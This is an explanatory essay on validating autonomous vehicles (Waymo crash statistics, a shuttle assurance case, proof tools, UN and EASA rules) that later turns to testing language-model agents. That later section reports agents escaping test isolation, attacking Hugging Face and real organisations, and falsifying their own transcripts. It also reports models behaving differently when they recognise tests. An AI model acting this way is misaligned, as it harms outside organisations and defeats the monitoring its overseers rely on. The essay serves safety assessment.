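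Suppose an update doubled the injury rate over the latest 10 million miles. The cars would have about 13 injury crashes instead of 7. The combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles, and the reduction would still be about 82 per cent. An analyst who looked at the new version separately would have reasonable warning, because a result that bad would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. Waymo's fleet drove some 50 million miles between April and June 2026, so it would cover 10 million miles in under three weeks.

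Serious injuries are too rare to give such a warning. At the current rate, 10 million miles produce about 0.1 serious crashes, and nobody could detect a doubling to 0.2. For the rarest harms, Waymo therefore has to rely on tests before each release. It judges each new version by separate criteria before it goes on the road, and uses service data to check the release process afterwards.

The surroundings change too. None of the cities in the comparison has much snow, so the record there is weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a northern winter. A new city may have unfamiliar tram tracks or school-bus markings. The human benchmark will also shift as more people buy cars that brake automatically, so a robotaxi could have a smaller advantage in ten years without getting any worse. A company that monitors its fleet well would report results separately for new places and new software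 versions, even when there is too little data for a comparison with human drivers.

### Testing on people who did not agree to it

The Austin school district objected to Waymo's driverless cars on the grounds that people crossing the road in front of them, unlike the passengers, have not chosen to be involved. In November 2025 it asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off times until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district's lawyer accused Waymo of "endangering our students while it attempts to implement a fix". Waymo refused the request, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026).

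The usual reply is that delaying deployment also harms people. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Pedestrians don't consent to the risk from learner drivers or drunk drivers either. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, human drivers covering the same distance would have had hundreds more injury crashes.

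This is a strong argument for putting a car on the road once there is good evidence that it is safer. It is weaker for the first release, because there is no service data yet and the company has to rely on simulations, track tests and supervised driving. The company therefore has reason to start with few cars and expand slowly.

The argument also does not justify every risk that a generally safe fleet creates. The district asked for a pause of a few hours a day around schools, which would have left most of the service running. Waymo could reply that its passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, and that human drivers pass stopped buses too. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo says it performs better around school buses than human drivers do, but to support this it would have to publish how often its vehicles and human drivers each pass a stopped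 bus.

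## How is the evidence combined into one decision?

A company that wants to run a driverless shuttle may have a proof, a million simulations and track results, which it must combine to decide whether to carry passengers. An assurance case links this evidence to the decision by splitting the safety claim into smaller claims and showing what supports each one. The method of combining the evidence needs as much scrutiny as the evidence itself, because combining two accurate failure rates incorrectly can give a total risk that is fifty times too low.

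### An assurance case for a shuttle

Suppose a shuttle carries people around a hospital site at 5 metres per second (18 km/h). A neural network looks for pedestrians in its camera images, and a simpler monitor uses a laser scanner to brake for any solid object ahead. The developers claim that the shuttle will hit a pedestrian at most once in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ times an hour. They support this with six smaller claims:

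| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The software commands full braking whenever the network or the monitor reports someone within 6.5 metres | Formal proof | The reported distance is accurate |
| The network misses at most 1 in 10,000 people in the shuttle's path | Labelled images from the site | Later images resemble these |
| The braking command follows the camera image within 0.3 seconds | Hardware-in-the-loop rig | Every shuttle has the same computer and cooling |
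| The shuttle stops within 5 metres of the command | Track trials | The tyres, load and road surface are similar |
| The monitor fails to brake for at most 1 person in 100 | Track trials with the network switched off | The dummies reflect the laser as people do |
| Someone steps into the shuttle's path at most once in 1,000 hours | Service with an attendant on board | People keep behaving as they did |

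These claims depend on each other. The proof uses 6.5 metres because the shuttle travels 1.5 metres during the delay and 5 metres while braking. If the network first detects a woman when she is 5 metres away, the developers have to count her as missed.

Suppose the track team then discovers that wet leaves reduce the shuttle's deceleration from 2.5 to 2 metres per second squared. The shuttle now needs 7.75 metres to stop, so the developers have to change the threshold in the code, repeat the proof and recount the image tests, because a person first detected at 7 metres now counts as a miss instead of a success. Without an assurance case, the track team might not know that its result affected anyone else's.

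### Multiplying the failure rates

The shuttle hits someone only if three things happen together. A person steps into its path, which the developers call a conflict, the network misses that person, and the monitor fails too. If the failures are independent, the risk per hour is:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹

This rate is one-tenth of the target. It is too low to measure directly, but the developers can measure each of the three rates.

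But fog can impair both the camera and the laser scanner. If it makes the monitor fail in half of the cases that the network misses, the risk is:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ × 1/2 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

The risk is now fifty times higher, and the shuttle misses its target by a factor of five.

Separate tests of the network and the monitor would not reveal the problem. Suppose 1 per cent of conflicts happen in fog. The network misses 1 per cent of people in fog and almost nobody in clear weather, so its average miss rate is 1 in 10,000. The monitor fails in half of the conflicts in fog and in 1 in 200 otherwise, so its average failure rate is about 1 in 100. Both averages match the table, but nearly all the network's misses happen in fog, where the monitor fails most often.

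A cautious assessor could start by assuming that the monitor always fails when the network does. That gives a risk of 10⁻⁷, and the developers would need evidence to claim a lower figure. They could identify the conditions in which the network misses people, recreate them on the track and test the monitor there. A monitor failure rate of one in ten in those conditions would be low enough to meet the target, so they don't need to demonstrate one in 100. About 30 independent tests without a failure would support a rate of one in ten at 95 per cent confidence. These may be the most valuable tests in the programme, but they help only if they resemble the real misses, including any not caused by fog.

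The operator could also keep the shuttle in its garage on foggy days. The assurance case would then need a new claim that someone or something reliably detects the fog.

The confidence levels need combining as well. If each of the three rates has its own 95 per cent bound and the bounds come from independent evidence, the chance that all three are right could be as low as 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence overall, each bound needs about 98.3 per cent confidence. The network would then have to detect about 41,000 people without a miss, instead of 30,000.

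### Each setting checks the one before

Koopman and Wagner (2018), in *Toward a framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, argue that road testing alone is unlikely to be a workable way to validate automated vehicles, and that simulations and difficult test scenarios are unlikely to be enough by themselves. They propose using more realistic tests to check the assumptions and simplifications behind less realistic ones. For the shuttle, the checks might look like this:

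| Setting | An assumption it makes | Where developers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The computer responds within 0.2 seconds | Rig |
| Rig | The network responds to simulated images as it does to real ones | Track |
| Track | People move as the dummy does | Service with an attendant |
| Service with an attendant | Next year's weather and pedestrians will be similar | Monitoring after approval |

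This is a better use of a track than repeating a random sample of simulated runs, because the shuttle would pass most of those runs even if the simulator had the wrong delay.

The developers also have to use the rig's results to correct the simulator. Suppose the rig shows that the delay is 0.3 seconds instead of the 0.2 assumed in the simulator. At 5 metres per second, the shuttle travels an extra half metre in that time. It may still pass every scenario on the rig, but a rig can run only a few thousand scenarios a day. Among a million simulated runs, some probably ended with less than half a metre to spare. The developers can find these new collisions only by correcting the delay and running the simulations again.

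Events in service can supply new scenarios in the same way. If an attendant reports that a man stepped out, noticed the shuttle and stepped back, the developers have one example of a behaviour they had not considered. They can vary his speed, how long he hesitates and the light in simulation, then test the worst cases on the track.

Koopman and Wagner also want vehicles to pass tests for the right reason, which they think is especially difficult when training data replace written requirements. They recommend observability points, places in the design where testers can see intermediate results. Suppose the shuttle stops for a dummy in all 300 track runs, but in 40 of them, according to the logs, only the monitor detected it. The shuttle has passed every test, but its network missed the dummy in 13 per cent of them. Unless these runs were much harder than normal service, the claim of 1 miss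 in 10,000 is wrong.

### Software that does the combining

People usually write assurance cases by hand, so a reviewer has to check every step of the argument. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates part of this work. The tool builds on Scenic, the language for describing test scenarios.

Developers divide the vehicle into components and write a contract for each. A contract states what the component guarantees under certain conditions, for example that a laser scanner measures distance to within 0.1 metres if there is no rain or snow. Developers can support a contract with a mathematical proof, simulations or an assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool then calculates a lower limit on the probability that the whole vehicle meets its requirement, and lists the evidence behind it.

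The main example is a car that must stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. It measures the gap with a radar, a laser and a camera system that uses machine learning, then takes the median, or middle, of the three readings. The argument has six steps:

1. Assume that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate in suitable weather.
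2. Prove that when both conditions hold, the median is also accurate to within 0.1 metres.
3. Run simulations to find out how often the median is accurate in all other conditions.
4. Prove that the software brakes fully whenever the measured gap is too small.
5. Assume that full braking slows the car by a stated amount with a probability of at least 99 per cent.
6. Prove that these results together keep the car at a safe distance.

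The second step works however badly the camera performs. If the true gap is 20 metres, for example, a radar reading of 20.1 and a laser reading of 19.9 keep the median between those two values, even if the camera reads 35. The proof therefore uses no information about the learned component.

The favourable conditions made up 35 per cent of the scenes, so the tool could spend its eight hours of simulation on the other 65 per cent. The distance measurement was wrong in 197 of the 3,643 runs that counted. Adding the scenes covered by the proof, the tool put the probability of an accurate measurement at 95.59 per cent or more. It then combined this with the figure for the brakes:

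95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%

This rule adds the two possible failure rates, 4.41 and 1 per cent. Unlike the multiplication for the shuttle, it remains valid if bad measurements and weak brakes tend to occur together. Vin and colleagues do assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, which lets them multiply the confidence levels. Two results, each with 99.9 per cent confidence, give an overall confidence of 99.8 per cent.

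Without the sensor guarantees, the tool had to test the measurement in all conditions, and eight hours of simulation supported only 91.55 per cent. With the guarantees, it passed that figure within 15 minutes. Both versions used the same proof about the software and the same assumption about the brakes, so the gain came from not testing the conditions that the sensor guarantees already covered.

The second example is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. Proofs and assumptions covered 53 per cent of the scenes, and 1,738 simulated flights in the remaining scenes produced no failures. The lower limit was 99.81 per cent, compared with 99.61 per cent from testing the whole drone for the same eight hours. The possible failure rate roughly halved, from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent, because about half of the scenes needed no tests. To reduce it a thousandfold in this way, the proofs and assumptions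 would have to cover about 99.9 per cent of the scenes.

Neither example shows that a real vehicle is safe. A limit of 94.59 per cent still allows a failure in about one run in 18. The simulation models the car's camera system by adding a little random noise to the true distance, without using a neural network. Vin and colleagues assumed the sensor and brake figures instead of measuring them, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. But the method prevents a common mistake, because every number in the result comes with a list of the proofs, tests and assumptions that produced it.

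Writing the proofs may also become much easier. The car's proofs took significant time to write by hand, while Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone's in a few minutes. A separate program, Lean 4, checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning. People still have to read the contracts carefully, because Lean cannot check whether they describe the right requirements.

The tool's rule for adding failures suits parts that must all work, such as the distance measurement and the brakes. It would not justify the shuttle's 10⁻⁹ figure, which depends on the monitor catching the network's errors. The developers would still need evidence about how often the two fail together.

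### What road authorities ask for

Vehicle regulators have started to base their rules on assurance cases, which they call safety cases. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* also lists as requirements an audited safety management system, which covers how the company works from development to service, and the reporting of serious events once the vehicles are on the road.

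The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that members of a 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no such arrangement.

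The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in October 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do, and a UN official expects it to take effect in January 2027. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that under the 1998 agreement, each country decides how much of the text to put into its own law. For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until the end of July 2027.

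The two versions also differ in who reviews the safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a government approval authority reviews it under the 1958 agreement and a designated assessor does so under the 1998 one. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the draft of the 1998 version would let authorities demand demonstrations, audits or more tests if the evidence did not convince them. The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles that combine performance tests with documents showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

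According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the UN rules said the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes sense for learned components, because developers could train a network to pass any fixed list of tests. But it depends heavily on the assessor's judgment. The shuttle's makers could submit good evidence for all six claims and report a risk of 10⁻⁹, and only an assessor who asked about fog would find the mistake.

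Several governments were already proposing changes in October 2026. Papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include a British list of requirements that have no matching instructions for assessors. Another British paper discusses approving the driving system separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier would not have to repeat the assessment for every model. Drawbacks include unclear legal responsibility and suppliers withholding information. An assessor could hardly judge whether two sensors fail together if each supplier kept its test results secret.

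In an end-to-end system, a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan's paper mentions that it is difficult to reproduce such a system's behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. It is also harder to build an assurance case for these systems. The shuttle's developers can test detection and braking separately because one component detects pedestrians and another responds. An end-to-end model may not output detections, in which case developers can't measure its miss rate and more of the evidence has to come from tests of the whole vehicle.

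### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation authorities pay more attention to how developers build the learned component. Developers following EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning define the conditions in which the component will work, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and verify the trained model. They verify it again after preparing it for the aircraft's computer. The guidance does not cover components that keep learning in service.

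SAE and EUROCAE, which write many of the standards that aviation authorities accept, began joint work in 2019 on ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for learned components. It is meant to give developers an agreed process for producing certification evidence, much as DO-178C does for conventional software.

The UN and EASA approaches would catch different mistakes in the shuttle. EASA's questions about data could reveal that the training images contain too little fog. The question of whether fog also disables the monitor fits more naturally in the UN safety case, which covers the complete vehicle. An assurance case for a learned component needs both kinds of question.

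### What to test again after an update

An assurance case also helps developers decide which tests to repeat. They start with the part that has changed and look for every claim that depends on it:

| Change to the shuttle | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Detection tests, tests on the shuttle's computer, monitor tests in the conditions of the new misses | Proof of the braking code, stopping distance |
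| New brake pads | Stopping distance, then the threshold and the detection count if it has changed | Delay before the command |
| New computer | Delay, detection after conversion | Stopping distance |
| New route | Frequency of conflicts, detection tests, stopping distance on the new surfaces | Delay before the command |

The monitor tests in the top row are necessary even though the monitor hasn't changed, which makes them easy to overlook. If the old network mostly missed people in fog and the new one mostly misses people in dark coats, the developers need to know how well the laser detects people in dark coats.

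Vin and colleagues give the same reason for dividing a vehicle into components. If developers test only the complete vehicle, any change invalidates all the results, whereas with separate contracts they need to retest only what has changed. This works only if the contracts include everything the other components rely on. Suppose a retrained network finds just as many pedestrians, but its detections flicker on and off, so the shuttle repeatedly brakes and releases the brakes and no longer stops within 5 metres. The network has still met its contract, which limited only the number of misses. Developers should therefore repeat some tests of the whole vehicle after every update, even when the assurance case suggests they don't need to.

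Authorities have to decide which updates need a new approval. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities regulate AI in vehicles by checking a company's processes, including how it manages data, verifies models, controls changes and monitors vehicles in service. One aim is to avoid having to reapprove a model after every update. This would help companies that retrain their networks often, and they could fix dangerous faults sooner. But a company can follow a good process and still release a bad update, and the proposal would leave more of the decision to the company that wants to release it. A reasonable compromise would be for the authority to agree in advance which tests each kind of update requires and which results would require the company to withdraw the update.

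Monitoring can then show whether the assumptions still hold. The shuttle's developers expect about 10 conflicts in 10,000 hours. If they record 30, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The risk of a collision is then three times what they calculated, even if nothing on the shuttle has changed.

Near misses could give a warning before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested two measures on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the estimated time to a collision scored 0.832. The recordings came from human drivers, and an automated shuttle may fail in other ways, so its developers would need to check that the same measures give a warning before the shuttle's own failures.

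## Does the same sequence work for language models and software agents?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and continues it. A software agent is a program that lets such a model act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Developers can take an agent through stages much like a car's, from simulation to limited release. But the results show less than they do for a car, because people use agents for more tasks than anyone can list and because a model may recognise that it is being tested. The tests can also do harm. In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into the systems of real organisations.

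### Why proofs about the model don't scale

Language models are the best-known foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. The National Academies committee concludes that it is not feasible to scale existing verification methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models.

Faster verifiers would not be enough, because a verification query also needs a set of inputs and a property to check. There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. With images, researchers could restrict the set to tiny changes that should not affect the answer. Text has no obvious equivalent, since one extra word turns "delete the backups" into "never delete the backups". The property is also hard to define, because nobody has an exact definition of harmful advice.

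### What engineers can still prove

A program written by a language model is still ordinary software, so engineers can prove things about it without analysing the model. Suppose an agent writes a function that sorts invoices by date. The engineers can require that the output is in date order and contains exactly the same invoices as the input. A separate checker, such as the one that checked the drone's proofs, can then confirm a proof that the function always meets both conditions. If the engineers forget the second condition, a function that returns an empty list will pass.

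Engineers can also prove properties of an agent's permissions. Suppose the agent drafts payments, and a short piece of conventional code releases a payment only after a person has approved the exact amount and recipient. Engineers can prove that no output from the agent will make this code release an unapproved payment. Like the proof of a vehicle's emergency monitor, this proof does not depend on the model behaving well.

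The proof does not show that the drafts are correct or that the person reads them before approving them. It also covers only the routes the engineers included. If the agent can reach the bank's website through a browser, it can bypass the approval code.

### From question sets to service

Each stage of testing an agent has a rough counterpart for a car:

| Stage for a software agent | Closest stage for a car | What it leaves out |
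|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of questions | Replay of recorded images | Anything that follows the first answer |
| Simulated environment, such as an invented company with fake emails | Closed-loop simulation | Situations its designers did not invent |
| Isolated system with real tools | Hardware-in-the-loop rig or test track | Real users and real consequences |
| Limited release | Operational trial | Rare failures and unusual users |
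| Monitoring in service | Service data | Harm that the monitor does not detect |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence. OpenAI first trains and tests a model in sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. Its employees then use the model for practical work, and finally the company releases it more widely. The model needs a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during the first stage, when it is less certain how the model will behave.

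Question sets are easy to run and repeat, but they miss failures that develop over time. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model might refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after the user has gradually changed the context. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, it has an 18 per cent chance of making at least one in a 200-step task.

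Software is easier to test than a car in one respect, because developers can run thousands of copies at once and restart an agent from a saved situation, whereas a team testing a car on a track can never recreate a run exactly. Before redeploying a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had earlier taken unwanted actions, this time with a new monitor and other safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI also reports that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it behaved more safely in use. These results are encouraging, but the company made the judgements itself, and catching a few known incidents is weak evidence that the safeguards would catch new ones.

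### An open range of tasks

The shuttle's developers could limit it to one hospital site and a speed of 5 metres per second. A general agent has no such operational domain, because its users decide what to ask for. A failure rate measured in tests holds only for a similar mix of tasks. The agent's developers don't know what mix it will face before release, and the mix may change whenever they give the agent a new tool.

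Some users also look for failures on purpose. A wording that makes a model give dangerous instructions might turn up once in a billion random prompts. After somebody finds it, thousands of people can copy it, so its frequency in random tests is a poor guide to the risk.

Operators can reduce the problem by narrowing the agent's job. If an agent only drafts payments, its developers can test it on a random sample of real invoices, measure its errors and prove that it can't release money. The sequence therefore works much better for such an agent than for a general assistant with internet access.

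### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model may behave differently when its instructions resemble a test, so its behavior in testing may differ from its behavior in use. Testers don't face this problem with physical systems such as cars, which don't brake more carefully because they are on a test track.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. After the training, the models more often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, a sign of what researchers call evaluation awareness. The study also found evidence that this awareness makes secret rule-breaking less likely.

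Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 per cent of the tasks it treats as real and 0.1 per cent of those it treats as tests. Testers would then measure the following rates:

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Measured rate of rule-breaking | Actual rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.82% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.19% | 1% |

At 20 per cent the error is modest, but at 90 per cent the agent appears five times safer than it is. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct the error. The measured rate could also fall from one version to the next simply because the newer version recognises more tests.

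Testers can separately examine the runs in which the model's reasoning never mentions a test, but the model may still have recognised one. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting limits that block further progress. OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward or penalise the model during training. Otherwise, the model could learn to omit incriminating thoughts from its reasoning without changing its actions.

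### When a test reaches the outside world

A car on a hardware-in-the-loop rig can't drive into the street, but an agent with real tools can affect outsiders if its isolation fails. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep completely separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

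The test was part of the cause, because the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had mostly been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the automated scorer worked. The agents also wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their records to check how they had reached an answer. They worked on ways to alter those records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents therefore went beyond recognising a test and tampered with the evidence that testers use.

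METR's figures are estimates. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read. They relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. These limitations don't cast doubt on the main finding, because OpenAI had itself disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment.

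The test statistics also become unreliable when isolation fails. If 1,200 agents share what they find, developers can't count them as 1,200 independent tests, because one agent's discovery may change the behaviour of hundreds of others.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The review covered more than 141,000 runs, according to Fortune (2026). If each case came from a single run, about one run in 47,000 was affected, and a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 2 per cent chance of including any of them.

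A few ordinary runs aren't enough to establish that a test environment is isolated, so developers need to treat isolation as a safety claim with its own evidence. Engineers can analyse the network's rules to check that no permitted connection leads outside, but this depends on a complete list of connections and services. They also need people or other agents to attack the real environment and look for routes that the list omits.

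OpenAI has since done this with its strongest models. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes three kinds of weakness the models found: ways out of the isolated virtual computers, new routes to the internet, and ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate. Finding such weaknesses in an exercise is much better than finding them during an attack on someone else. But a boundary that holds against today's strongest model may not hold against the next one, so the company has to repeat the exercise for each new model.

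OpenAI also concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone, and it now monitors models in most settings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after detection. In July, the agents began exchanging messages about three days before the attack, so this response would have been quick enough if the monitor had detected the first messages. It would be far too slow to stop an agent that could delete a company's files in seconds, so such an agent needs permissions that prevent the deletion.

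### Safety cases before training

A pedestrian-detection network can't hurt anyone during training, because it only processes stored images. But an agent may run code and use tools while it trains. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. Developers of such agents therefore need some assurance before training begins.

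*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why their most advanced systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). It regards full safety cases, equivalent to the assurance cases used in other industries, as a goal to work towards. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation, because new abilities emerge as models become more capable.

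The guidelines cover the model's training, containment and monitoring. For example, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks and should attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model. They should store agents' records so nobody can alter them later, which would help with the kind of tampering METR found. An alert system should be able to pause a run automatically. The guidelines do not cover a model's use after training, which would need a separate argument.

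A later OpenAI proposal would require companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base these levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without passing one of these levels.

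Westover (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He argues that reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to approve, and that companies could continue dangerous development with official approval. He adds that only blocking dangerous releases does nothing about model theft, and may discourage companies from running tests in which a model could behave badly. He would prefer immediate limits on AI development while researchers work out how to assess the risk.

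Westover's objection is strongest against a claim that a general agent will behave well whatever people ask of it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, and a general agent has no fixed context. A claim that one training run can't reach the internet is much narrower, and engineers can test it. Even that claim needs strong evidence, as the weaknesses OpenAI found in October show.

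### Foundation models inside vehicles and robots

Developers are also adding foundation models to cars, drones and robots. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these models to assist with perception and planning, but not to control the machine directly. A model would turn camera images into an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of objects and their positions. Engineers could then use formal methods on the software that reasons from this description, and would also add runtime assurance.

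Besides a label, the description should give the evidence for each pedestrian detection, its uncertainty, and how long and under what conditions it remains valid. Suppose the model estimates that a person is 12 metres ahead of the shuttle, accurate to within 1 metre, from an image taken 0.1 seconds ago. The shuttle has since travelled half a metre, so the braking code should assume that the person could be as close as 10.5 metres. Engineers can prove that the code always makes this correction. When the model can't interpret part of an image, it should output "unknown" so that the shuttle can slow down instead of treating the space as empty.

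Zheng and colleagues would also let foundation models draft specifications and test scenarios, as long as independent tools check the results wherever engineers can define what is correct. Their proposal is a research agenda. Its weakest step is still turning the image into a description, which developers would have to test on real images.
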